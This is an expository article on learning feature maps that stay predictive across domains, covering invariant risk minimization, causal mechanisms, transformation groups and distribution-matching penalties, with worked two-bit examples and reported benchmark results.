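# Learning Feature Maps That Preserve a Causal Mechanism Across Domains, and Why the Search Is Hard

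## Domains, mechanisms and feature maps

Invariant feature learning is a branch of machine learning that uses data from several sources to work out which patterns will also hold in new ones. Each source, such as a hospital, camera, country or year, has its own data distribution and is called a domain (many papers say "environment"). A model that predicts well in its training domains often predicts badly in another, commonly because it relies on a correlation that holds only in the training domains.

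*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network can do well in training by using the colour of the ground, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) documents such failures in real photographs. ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service, labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" was missing from the top five labels, though one list included "water" and "seashore" and the other included "mammal". The paper also measures the effect with images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. A classifier trained on ten locations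 in the American Southwest got 19% of new images from those locations wrong, and 41% of images from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the other locations was still more than double. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. These error rates date from 2018, but researchers still use the images as a test. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with photographs from the African savanna.

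### What the feature map has to do

Let X be the input, such as the pixels of an image, and Y the target. A feature map Φ is a function from inputs to features, and a classifier turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to find a Φ for which P(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every domain. If a photograph from Ireland and a photograph from India have the same feature value, the chance that the animal is a cow should be the same for both.

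Ground colour does not meet this condition. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one domain stand on green pasture and 90% in the other, so green ground is evidence of different strength in the two domains. A feature whose relation to the target changes between domains in this way is called spurious. The animal's shape has the same relation to the target in both domains, and a predictor that uses only such features is called an invariant predictor.

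Invariance alone is easy to get. A map that sends every photograph to the same value is invariant across domains where cows are equally common, but it carries no information about Y. A useful map must also be informative about Y, and most of the difficulty comes from requiring both at once.

For a predictor f, let the risk Rₑ(f) be its average loss in domain e. Ordinary training uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the training data and picks the f with the lowest average loss over the pool, without requiring invariance. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, notes that ERM is essentially the best one can do if future domains come from the same source as the training domains, and one cares about average performance and knows nothing else. ERM can fail when a new domain lies outside the range of the training domains.

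Domain generalization is the problem of learning a predictor for domains that supplied no training data. A common measure of success is the worst case, the largest value of Rₑ(f) over all domains of interest, including unsampled ones. Pooling data from different domains is a poor start because it discards the record of which domain each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this happened with MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled the writers so that training and test data would look alike, which removed the evidence of what stays stable from one writer to the next.

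### Mechanisms and interventions

Nothing guarantees that an informative invariant map exists. The main reason to expect one comes from the theory of causation. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Arjovsky works with a small one:

- X1 ← noise
- Y ← X1 + noise
- X2 ← βY + noise

All three noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. Each line is a causal mechanism, the equation that produces one variable from its direct causes. An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. For example, changing β is an intervention on X2, and each value of β gives a different domain.

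A linear regression of Y on X1 alone has coefficient 1, whatever β is. With both variables, the coefficients are 1/(β² + 1) on X1 and β/(β² + 1) on X2. At β = 10 these are about 0.01 and 0.10, so the prediction depends almost entirely on X2, which is sensible in that domain because X2 is close to 10Y. But in a domain where β = −200, the coefficients fitted at β = 10 give a prediction of roughly −20Y. The error is unbounded because β can be arbitrarily large.

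The regression on X1 still holds because of modularity, the assumption that intervening on other variables leaves the mechanism of Y unchanged. A structural causal model factors the joint distribution into the distribution of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention on X2 replaces only the factor P(X2 | Y), so P(Y | X1) does not change. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X2) is proportional to P(X2 | Y) times P(Y), so it generally changes when the mechanism of X2 changes. Effects of the target are therefore risky predictors, even though they are often excellent ones in training.

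Modularity does not cover interventions on Y itself. If two hospitals define a disease differently, the mechanism of the diagnosis differs between them and the argument no longer applies. Arjovsky and colleagues relax the condition slightly by letting the amount of noise in Y vary within limits, since this does not change the best prediction. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) adds the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis that a small change in a distribution usually alters only a few of the causal factors. This empirical claim is plausible in many settings, but modularity does not imply it.

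Photographs fit this scheme less neatly. Pixels do not cause one another, so no subset of them can serve as X1, and the stable feature has to be computed from all of them. It is also debatable whether an animal's shape causes the label, because a person looked at the picture and wrote "cow", or whether the animal's being a cow caused the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues present this question as a debate between two fictional students.

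### From economics to machine learning

The idea of a relation that survives changes elsewhere in a system comes from econometrics. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called this property autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. He gave the example of a car on a flat, dry road, where one can measure a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. That relation fails as soon as some working part of the car changes, but the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger class of possible structures. He wrote that constructing such relations is "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art," and did not think that logic or mathematics could pick them out.

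A year earlier, Haavelmo had also shown how to calculate the effect of a policy by changing the equation for the variable that the government controls and keeping all the others. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) traces this step through Strotz and Wold to the do-operator of modern causal inference. Strotz and Wold deleted the equation outright in 1960, and the do-operator erases the arrows pointing into the manipulated variable in a causal diagram.

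Machine learning took up the subject much later. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues asked how the causal direction of a task affects learning. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), they started from the intuition that a classifier built on causal mechanisms should be as invariant as the mechanisms themselves, but many classifiers turned out to predict a cause from its effects.

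In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) then reversed the inference. If predictions from causes stay valid under intervention, one can search the data for predictions that stay valid and treat them as candidates for the causal ones. Their method, invariant causal prediction, selects from variables already measured, whereas invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the features from raw inputs. Both methods are meant to infer, from data in several domains, part of what Haavelmo had left to judgement.

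### An example with two bits

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a case small enough to work by hand. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is two bits, X1 and X2, each also +1 or −1. X1, which stands for the animal's shape, agrees with Y 75% of the time in every domain. X2, which stands for the background, agrees with Y 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in another and 10% at test. Given Y, the two bits are independent.

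| Chance that Y = +1, given | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| X2 = +1 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| X1 = +1 and X2 = −1 | 25% | 43% | 96% |

Only the first row is constant. The last row shows that giving the classifier the whole input does not help, because the correct prediction when the bits conflict depends on the domain.

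ERM pools the training domains. With equal amounts of data from each, X2 agrees with Y 85% of the time in the pool, and X1 agrees 75% of the time. When the two bits agree, the predictor with the lowest loss predicts their shared value. Suppose instead that X1 = +1 and X2 = −1. For Y to be +1, X1 must be right and X2 wrong, which has probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. For Y to be −1, X1 must be wrong and X2 right, which has probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. The second case is nearly twice as likely, so the predictor predicts −1. By symmetry, it predicts +1 when X1 = −1 and X2 = +1, so its prediction always has the sign of X2.

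That predictor is right 90% and 80% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at test. A predictor that copies X1 is right 75% of the time everywhere. Kamath and colleagues also compare test losses, measured as half the squared error. The ERM predictor has a loss of 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 from always outputting zero. The best predictor based on X1 has a loss of 0.375.

Much the same happens with real images. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured MNIST digits red or green so that the digit and the colour matched the label at these same rates. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% at test. The same kind of network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% at test.

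More data would not help ERM here, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. It would help in the cow example, where shape identifies a cow every time and green ground only 90% of the time. Arjovsky observes that ordinary training would learn to rely on shape if it had unlimited photographs. With limited photographs, and a network that has more parameters than examples, training instead favours whichever pattern is easier to learn. A larger dataset would therefore fix only the failure with the cows, although people often describe both failures as reliance on spurious correlations.

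In the two-bit case, an analyst who keeps the domains separate can use the gap between 90% and 80% to see that the relation between X2 and Y changes, and drop X2. Pooling the data hides this change because it leaves only one figure, 85%. Kamath and colleagues show that if invariance must hold for every rate of agreement between X2 and Y, only two predictors qualify, the constant zero and one that depends on X1 alone.

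An invariant predictor protects against the worst domain but can be a poor choice for a typical one. Dropping X2 lowers accuracy on the training domains by ten percentage points, and a predictor that copies X2 would still be more accurate in any new domain where X2 agrees with Y more than 75% of the time. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that, in the cow example, background colour remains useful wherever most of the animals stand on their usual ground.

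### Three questions to keep apart

One can check every possible feature map by hand when the input is two bits, but not when it is thousands of pixels or dozens of measured variables. In these larger cases, the search for Φ raises three questions whose answers are largely independent.

Even unlimited data may not determine the right map. Suppose X2 had agreed with Y 85% of the time in both training domains. X2 would then have looked invariant and more useful than X1, and no method could have learned from the data alone that it would fail later. Kamath and colleagues conclude that a small range of training domains is in general not enough to find the invariant predictors for a broad class of domains, though it can be enough if the domains are related in certain ways.

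A second question is whether an algorithm can find the map in reasonable time. Fifty measured variables have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that merely deciding whether a non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear relations and two domains, so there is very probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. The problem stays hard when the data determine the answer.

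The resulting predictor may not do better in practice than one trained in the ordinary way. Samples are finite, optimizers stop early, and the test domains may never reverse a correlation as the two-bit example does. Beery and colleagues saw no improvement over their baseline in an early experiment with their camera traps, though the method they adapted trains features to look alike across locations, which is a different kind of invariance from the one defined above.

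### Predicting well without recovering the causes

A feature map can support invariant prediction without separating the individual causes. Suppose that Y depends on the sum of two latent variables, Z1 + Z2. We cannot measure latent variables directly, and here we observe them only through pixels, which an unknown mixing function produces. A feature map that outputs the sum is enough to predict Y, and P(Y | Z1 + Z2) is the same in every domain as long as the mechanism of Y stays the same. But a scientist cannot use the sum alone to determine Z1 or how Z1 affects Z2. Causal representation learning aims to recover the separate variables, and often the causal graph that links them.

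Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, show that invariance determines only the overall function from observations to prediction, even when the domains arise from interventions of any strength on all the latent causes of Y. It does not determine the latent variables, because a learner can transform them with any invertible function and have the final classifier undo the transformation, which leaves every prediction unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only to make predictions that hold up in new domains, but recovering the variables themselves requires further assumptions about the mixing function, the causal model or the kind of data available.

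## The transformations a feature map ignores

A feature map can be described by the differences it ignores. If Φ gives two photographs the same value, no classifier that uses only Φ can tell them apart, however much their pixels differ. A fibre is the set of all inputs with a given value of Φ, and every input lies in exactly one fibre. A classifier can work equally well with any relabelling of the values.

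A preserving transformation is a change T of the input with Φ(T(x)) = Φ(x) for every x. It can move an input anywhere within its fibre but never out of it. Preserving transformations are closed under composition, because if S and T both preserve Φ, then Φ(S(T(x))) = Φ(T(x)) = Φ(x). Some have no inverse, such as one that sends every input in a fibre to a single representative. The invertible ones form a group, meaning that they include the identity (which changes nothing), the composition of any two members and the inverse of every member. Some work on latent variables starts instead from the equivalence relation of lying in the same fibre, which carries the same information.

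### The matching problem

Suppose that Y depends on the input only through a causal feature g(X), such as an animal's shape. Ideally, exactly the same transformations would preserve the feature map Φ and g. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, prove that this condition determines Φ up to a relabelling of its values. They also show that one can compute g from Φ if and only if every transformation that preserves Φ also preserves g. Otherwise, two inputs could have the same value of Φ but different values of g, and swapping them while leaving all others alone would preserve Φ but not g. A swap is invertible, so the result also holds if we consider only the invertible transformations that preserve each map, which form a group. The matching problem is to find a Φ whose group equals that of g, without knowing g.

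If the group of Φ is too large, it contains transformations that change g, and Φ discards causal information. If it is too small, Φ keeps information that g does not contain, some of which may be spurious. Discarding too much is the more serious error. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that, for their causal model, some classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every domain if and only if Φ retains all the information about the causal feature. A classifier cannot recover what Φ has discarded, but it can ignore extra information, although training may not lead it to do so.

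The two-bit example has four inputs, and an invertible transformation that preserves a feature map can only permute the inputs within each fibre. X1 has two fibres of two inputs each, so its group contains 2! × 2! = 4 transformations.

| Feature map | Fibres | Invertible preserving transformations | Chance that Y = +1, given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | four, with one input each | 1 | changes between domains |
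| X1 | two, with two inputs each | 4 | 75% or 25% in every domain |
| X2 | two, with two inputs each | 4 | changes between domains |
| X1·X2 | two, with two inputs each | 4 | 50% in every domain |
| Constant | one, with all four inputs | 24 | 50% in every domain |

Group size does not single out X1, since X2 and the product have groups of the same size. X2 makes both errors, because its group contains the flip of X1, which destroys causal information, and lacks the flip of X2, which is harmless.

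Invariance does not single out X1 either, because the product X1·X2 is also invariant. The product is +1 when the two bits agree, which happens 70% of the time in the first training domain, 65% in the second and 30% at test. But Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whether or not the bits agree, so P(Y | X1·X2) is the same in every domain and the product carries no information about Y. Of the fifteen ways to divide the four inputs into fibres, three give the same P(Y | Φ) in every domain: the constant, the product and X1, of which only X1 is informative about Y.

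### Training on one domain with known transformations

Wang and colleagues assume that someone already knows transformations that preserve g, which they call causal invariant transformations, so they don't have to search for g itself. In their model, Y = m(g(X), η), where the noise η is independent of g(X). The noise may still depend on X as a whole, and that dependence may differ between domains. The two-bit example fits this model, with g(X) = X1 and Y = X1·η, where η is +1 with probability 75%. Neither bit alone carries information about η, but the pair does, because X1·X2 equals η whenever X2 equals Y, which happens 90% of the time in the first training domain and 10% at test.

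Their first theorem is that, when g is known, the best predictor based on g(X) in a single domain has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all domains that obey the model. This is because every domain has a counterpart with the same inputs, in which the noise is independent of the whole input. In the counterpart, nothing in the input beyond g(X) helps prediction, so no other predictor can beat the one based on g(X), whose loss is the same in both domains. In the two-bit example, that predictor is X1/2, with the loss of 0.375 that Kamath and colleagues calculated.

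The second theorem assumes that the learner knows all the transformations that preserve g, rather than g itself. The learner takes data from one domain and looks for the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss over all transformed versions of the data. The theorem guarantees that the best predictor based on g(X) is among the solutions. The proof uses the transformation that sends every input in a fibre to the same representative. In the two-bit example, this can mean setting X2 to +1 in every input, which leaves only X1 useful for prediction.

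There may be infinitely many preserving transformations, so Wang and colleagues ask how few are enough. They define a causal essential set as a collection of preserving transformations that can carry any input to any other input in the same fibre of g in finitely many steps. They prove in their third theorem that minimizing ordinary loss on one domain, subject to h(T(x)) = h(x) for every T in the essential set, yields exactly the best predictors based on g(X).

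In the two-bit example, the flip of X2 alone is an essential set. The constraint h(X1, X2) = h(X1, −X2) leaves only functions of X1, so data from the first training domain are enough to find X1/2. Ordinary training on the same data gives a predictor whose output always has the same sign as X2. The flip and the identity form a group of two elements, half the size of the full group of X1. This smaller group is enough for the theorem because it connects the inputs in each fibre.

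### Experiments with images

In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. Their method, RICE, finds the largest difference between the network's output for an image and its outputs for transformed versions of that image, then adds a multiple of that difference to the usual loss.

The first test of RICE used coloured digits. In training, each digit had two possible foreground colours and two possible background colours, and at test the colours were random. RICE scored 96.9%, using the original black-and-white digits as the transformed versions. ERM scored 13.3% with the same training images, and the best of five other methods scored 28.1%. Those five methods also used the black-and-white images, but had no penalty for treating the two versions of a digit differently. But the test favours RICE, because the transformation removes all colour, and anyone who could apply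 it to the test images would not need RICE.

PACS is a harder test. It contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and each style serves as a domain. Wang and colleagues tested on each style in turn after training on the other three. They learned the transformations with CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another. They trained CycleGAN only on the three training styles, so it never produced images in the test style. The table gives accuracy in per cent on each test style.

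| Method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.2 | 84.7 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| ERM with the translated images added | 96.2 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 85.7 |
| RICE | 96.8 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 88.4 |

The gain came from requiring similar outputs for an image and its translations, as the theory would predict. Adding the translated images to the training set made almost no difference. The improvement was smaller on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. Average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.3%, and accuracy on the hardest collection rose from 64.3% to 69.2%. Another method averaged 78.6%, but Wang and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier benchmark and give no error bars, so a difference of less than one point means little.

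RICE also did much better than ERM when both were trained on a single domain, as the theorems allow. When tested on one VLCS collection, a network trained on only one other collection beat the network trained on all three.

### Does rotation preserve a digit's meaning?

All of this depends on the transformations preserving the causal feature. Wang and colleagues say that rotating or flipping a digit doesn't change its meaning, and they use rotation by one degree to illustrate an essential set. But Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, point out that a half-turn turns a 6 into a 9.

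The claim in its exact form still fails if the rotations are restricted to small angles. Preserving transformations are closed under composition, so if a one-degree rotation preserved the meaning of every image, then 180 of them, which make a half-turn, would too. A small rotation preserves the meaning only of digits that are roughly upright, so it is not a preserving transformation as defined above. A penalty that compares upright digits with slightly tilted copies may still work well, but the theorems do not cover it.

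Colour raises a similar problem. Changing the colour of a handwritten digit is harmless, but Vuong and colleagues show a picture of a traffic light where the same change alters the label. Whether a transformation preserves the causal feature depends on the target as well as the image.

### Where the transformations come from

Prior knowledge is the simplest source of these transformations. Wang and colleagues argue that it is easier to know that a cow's background is irrelevant than to write down which function of the pixels gives the cow's outline. That is plausible for cows, but such knowledge can easily be slightly wrong, as in the digits example. Learned translation requires less knowledge, but someone still has to decide that style is irrelevant and check that the translated images keep their shapes. The PACS examples kept their shapes, although CycleGAN sometimes blurred the picture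 or put grass behind a dog.

**Matched pairs.** *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) uses pairs of images of the same object. In the paper's model, the object, such as a person or an item of clothing, determines the causal features, and the domain affects only the others. The feature map must therefore give two images of one object the same features, even when the images come from different domains. Training minimizes classification loss plus a penalty on the distance between the features of matched images.

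Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the causal features cannot be identified, even when the data include interventions on the domain and the identity of the object in each image. The functions that map objects to causal features, features to pixels, and features to labels can all change together without changing the distribution of the observations. Matched pairs therefore do not fully determine which objects should share a feature value. A map that gave every object its own value would satisfy all the pairs, but it would give different values to objects with the same causal features. With unlimited data, these extra distinctions do not harm prediction, because in their model the domain does not affect an object's label.

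Mahajan and colleagues measured the value of the pairs on digits rotated by a different angle in each domain, training at 30°, 45° and 60° and testing at 0° and 90°. No two images of a digit differ by more than a quarter-turn, so the 6 and the 9 stay distinct. ERM scored 76.2%, and training with the true pairs scored 89.7%. The true pairs are often unknown, so they also developed MatchDG, which estimates them. It starts with random pairs of the same class from different domains, learns features that bring paired images together, and repeatedly re-pairs each image with the nearest one of the same class from another domain. MatchDG scored 83.6%, although only about 29% of its matches were correct.

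Mahajan and colleagues had mixed results on chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumonia, and they created a spurious feature by shifting all the healthy training images downwards. Combining MatchDG with pairs made by altering each image raised accuracy from 55.1% under ERM to 64.3% on one hospital dataset and from 53.4% to 57.6% on another. On a third, accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 60.9% for ERM and 63.3% for IRM.

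**Hypotheses tested on one domain.** Mouli and Ribeiro start from a list of known transformation groups, such as quarter-turns, vertical flips and permutations of the colour channels. They require the network to be invariant to every group on the list unless the training data contradict that invariance. This default needs a justification, because upright training images contain no direct evidence about rotated ones. Mouli and Ribeiro assume that people who collect data try to vary whatever matters to the task and put less effort into varying the rest. The lack of tilted images is then evidence that tilt does not affect the label.

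The method averages the transformations in each group to get a projection onto the directions in input space that the group leaves unchanged. It uses these projections to rank the network's possible weights by how many groups they are invariant to, and a penalty favours the most invariant weights. The penalty is set as strong as possible while keeping validation accuracy within 5% of the best. Invariance to rotation should fail this test on a full set of digits if it makes 6 and 9 indistinguishable, because about a tenth of the predictions would then be wrong.

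Mouli and Ribeiro tested networks on twelve tasks with digits and number sequences. Ordinary networks failed whenever the test required an invariance that the training data did not show, and networks with every invariance built in failed whenever the label depended on one of the transformations. The penalized networks reached high accuracy on all twelve tasks.

The order of the transformations also matters. Suppose the task is to predict an image's angle of rotation, and horizontal shifts are irrelevant. If an image is shifted before it is rotated, the result is generally not a horizontal shift of the image rotated without the shift. In one experiment, a network invariant to horizontal shifts scored 100% in training but 75% on images shifted before rotation.

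Mouli and Ribeiro therefore define a stronger condition, counterfactual group invariance. The feature must have the same value for the actual input and for the input that the same process would have produced with a different irrelevant transformation. The two conditions are equivalent when the irrelevant transformations form a normal subgroup, meaning that undoing any available transformation, applying an irrelevant one and then redoing the one that was undone always has the same effect as an irrelevant transformation.

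Their model also assumes that the irrelevant transformations are statistically independent of the label, and the two-bit example shows why this matters. In the first training domain, a predictor that copies X2 is right 90% of the time, and using X1 as well does not improve its accuracy. Requiring invariance to the flip of X2 lowers accuracy to 75%, while requiring invariance to the flip of X1 leaves it at 90%. A test based on accuracy in that domain would therefore select the wrong symmetry. The approach is suited to variation missing from the training data, but it does not protect against misleading correlations in that data.

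Causal inference also uses groups to judge whether a causal explanation is typical, rather than to determine which inputs belong in the same fibre. Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2017), in *Group invariance principles for causal generative models*, assume that a cause arises independently of the mechanism that acts on it. A random transformation of the cause should then usually leave a suitable summary of the effect unchanged. Their example is a picture of a red triangle that seems to cover part of a yellow square. The edges in the picture lie on seven straight lines. If the triangle is in front, rotating the square leaves the count at seven. If the yellow shape is in front and its outline happens to fit the triangle, almost any rotation adds at least two lines, so the original picture would be a suspicious coincidence.

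### What the transformations replace

Vuong and colleagues argue that learning an invariant predictor from one domain replaces the need for many domains with a need for all the preserving transformations. In their model, a causal factor and a spurious factor together generate the input, and Y depends only on the causal one. The preserving transformations can change the spurious factor to any value. If the training data cover every value of the causal factor, then applying all the transformations produces every combination of the two factors, as a sufficiently diverse collection of domains would. Vuong and colleagues consider access to all the transformations impractical.

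They are right that the theorems for a single domain replace data with knowledge. But the knowledge can be much easier to obtain than the data, because a small essential set of transformations may generate all the others needed. Their equivalence also assumes that the spurious factor is independent of Y given the causal factor, and the two-bit example violates this assumption. ERM still relies on X2 there, even though both training domains contain all four combinations of the bits. Knowing that flipping X2 is harmless solves the problem, so in this case knowing the transformation helps more than having data on every combination.

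*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm can find the transformations by itself in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the target function is invariant to an unknown group H inside a known finite group G, and that it is chosen at random from the functions invariant to H, which rules out accidental symmetries. The algorithm draws random members of G and fits a regression with and without invariance to each one. It keeps the members for which the constraint raises held-out error by no more than a small tolerance. A number of these proportional to the logarithm of the size of H is enough to generate H with high probability.

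The running time depends on H's share of G, because random draws from G have to land in H fairly often. If G consists of all permutations of the four two-bit inputs, the group of X1 makes up one sixth of it. With a hundred inputs in two equal fibres, the share falls to about one in 10²⁹. The result is useful when someone can name a modest group in advance, such as a finite set of rotations, and the true symmetries make up a large share of it.

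Even then, the algorithm finds the symmetries of the relation between X and Y in a single distribution, which may differ from those of the causal feature. In the first training domain of the two-bit example, the chance that Y = +1 is about 96%, 25%, 75% or 4%, depending on the input. Since all four values differ, only the identity leaves them unchanged, and the matching feature map keeps both bits. The learner cannot tell from this distribution alone that flipping X2 preserves the causal feature, so it needs outside knowledge or a second domain for comparison.

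## Which distribution should stay the same across domains

A learner with data from a second domain can look for what has stayed the same, but researchers disagree about which distribution to compare. Some require the distribution of the features, P(Φ(X)), to be the same in every domain. Others require the distribution of the features within each class, P(Φ(X) | Y), to be the same. A third group requires the distribution of the target given the features, P(Y | Φ(X)), to be the same. All three groups call their condition "invariance", but a feature map can satisfy one and fail the others, as the two-bit example shows.

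| Feature map | Same P(Φ(X))? | Same P(Φ(X) \| Y)? | Same P(Y \| Φ(X))? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | no | no | no |
| X1 | yes | yes | yes |
| X2 | yes | no | no |
| X1·X2 | no | no | yes |
| Constant | yes | yes | yes |

X2 is +1 half the time in every domain, including the test domain, because only its agreement with Y changes. Of the fifteen ways to divide the inputs into fibres, only X1, X2 and the constant keep P(Φ(X)) the same. X2 has the lowest training loss of the three, so a learner that matched feature distributions perfectly would select X2, the spurious bit. Requiring P(Φ(X) | Y) to stay the same leaves only X1 and the constant.

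### Penalties that match feature distributions

Matching P(Φ(X)) requires no labels, which makes it attractive for unsupervised domain adaptation. In that problem, the learner has labelled data from a source domain but only unlabelled inputs from the target domain, where people will use the model. In domain generalization, the same penalties compare the training domains with one another.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three components together. A feature extractor computes Φ(x), a label predictor uses it to predict the class, and a domain classifier uses it to predict which domain the example came from. Let A be the average label loss on source examples. Let B be the domain classifier's average loss on source examples plus its average loss on target examples. The objective is

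E = A − λB

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The feature extractor and the label predictor minimize E, while the domain classifier maximizes it by reducing its own loss B. With learning rate μ, each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the features of examples from both domains, then A and B.
2. Change the label predictor's parameters v to reduce A: v ← v − μ ∂A/∂v.
3. Change the domain classifier's parameters w to reduce B: w ← w − μλ ∂B/∂w.
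4. Change the feature extractor's parameters u to reduce A and increase B: u ← u − μ(∂A/∂u − λ ∂B/∂u).

A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier produces the minus sign in the last step. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so ordinary training software can carry out all the updates.

The error rate ε of a domain classifier also gives a distance between two domains, 2(1 − 2ε). The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. Given both bits of the example, the best domain classifier predicts the first training domain when the bits agree and the second when they differ. It is wrong 47.5% of the time, so the distance is 0.1. A classifier given only X2 does no better than chance, so the distance is 0.

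Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no second classifier. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two feature vectors. Let s and s′ be the features of two examples from one domain, and t and t′ those of two examples from the other. Then, in the form that *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives,

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 × mean k(s, t)

where the first two means leave out the pairing of an example with itself. To use it as a penalty, one computes the three means on a batch, adds a multiple of MMD² to the label loss, and updates the feature map to reduce the total. If the two distributions are the same, examples are as similar across domains as within them, and the terms cancel on average.

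The kernel determines which differences between distributions are detected. A linear kernel, the dot product, compares only the mean feature vectors. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that it therefore cannot tell apart every pair of different distributions, whereas a Gaussian kernel can. On the two bits, the linear kernel gives 0, because each bit averages 0 in both training domains, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives about 0.002. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) combines several kernels and applies them to the last layers of a network, where features are most specific to the task.

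Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, match covariances instead. Their penalty is

‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²)

where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the d features in the two domains. At each step, one computes both matrices on a batch, subtracts one from the other, adds up the squared entries and divides by 4d². The two bits have covariance 0.4 in the first training domain and 0.3 in the second, so the penalty is 0.02/16 = 0.00125. For X2 alone it is 0. The penalty does not register a difference in means, since adding a constant to every feature in one domain leaves the covariances unchanged.

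A constant feature map would also make the penalty zero, so Sun and Saenko train with the label loss as well, and choose λ so that the two terms end up roughly equal. In one of their tests, the distance between the covariances grew at least 100 times larger without the penalty than with it.

The number of domain pairs to compare grows quadratically with the number of domains. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) avoid comparing every pair by forming two batches at each step, each mixing all the domains in random proportions, and computing a single distance between them. In a synthetic test, their strongest penalty removed all usable information about the domain, but accuracy on the target fell to 54.2%. They attribute this drop to a strong correlation between domain and target. However, their equations make the two independent,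 and one of the measured factors depends only on the target. Using that factor alone would give perfect invariance and about 69% accuracy, so the strongest penalty discarded information that it could have kept.

### Errors forced by different class frequencies

Suppose that half the patients at one hospital have a disease, but only a tenth at another, and that a perfect classifier exists. Take 1,000 patients from each. If P(Φ(X)) is the same at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only Φ will diagnose the disease in the same expected number of patients at each. If that number is 500, the classifier can be right about everyone at the first hospital, but at least 400 of its diagnoses at the second are wrong. If it is 100, the classifier misses at least 400 patients at the first. If it is in between, both hospitals have errors. The total is never below 400, so the two error rates add up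 to at least 0.4.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general lower bound for two classes. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the error rates in the two domains. Let d(Y) be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class frequencies, and d(Φ) the same distance between the feature distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If d(Y) is at least as large as d(Φ), then

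ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Φ))²

The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound d(Y), the distance between the true class frequencies in the two domains, by way of the predicted class frequencies. The distance between the true and predicted frequencies is at most √ε₁ in one domain and √ε₂ in the other. The distance between the two sets of predictions is at most d(Φ), because processing the features cannot make their distributions easier to distinguish. Hence d(Y) ≤ √ε₁ + d(Φ) + √ε₂. The bound follows because (√ε₁ + √ε₂)² is at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂).

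For the two hospitals, d(Y)² is about 0.147, so perfect matching gives a lower bound of 0.073, much weaker than the 0.4 from counting patients. But the formula also covers partial matching, with the minimum error rising as the match gets closer. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and shows that it also applies to a popular variant that gives the domain classifier the label predictions along with the features.

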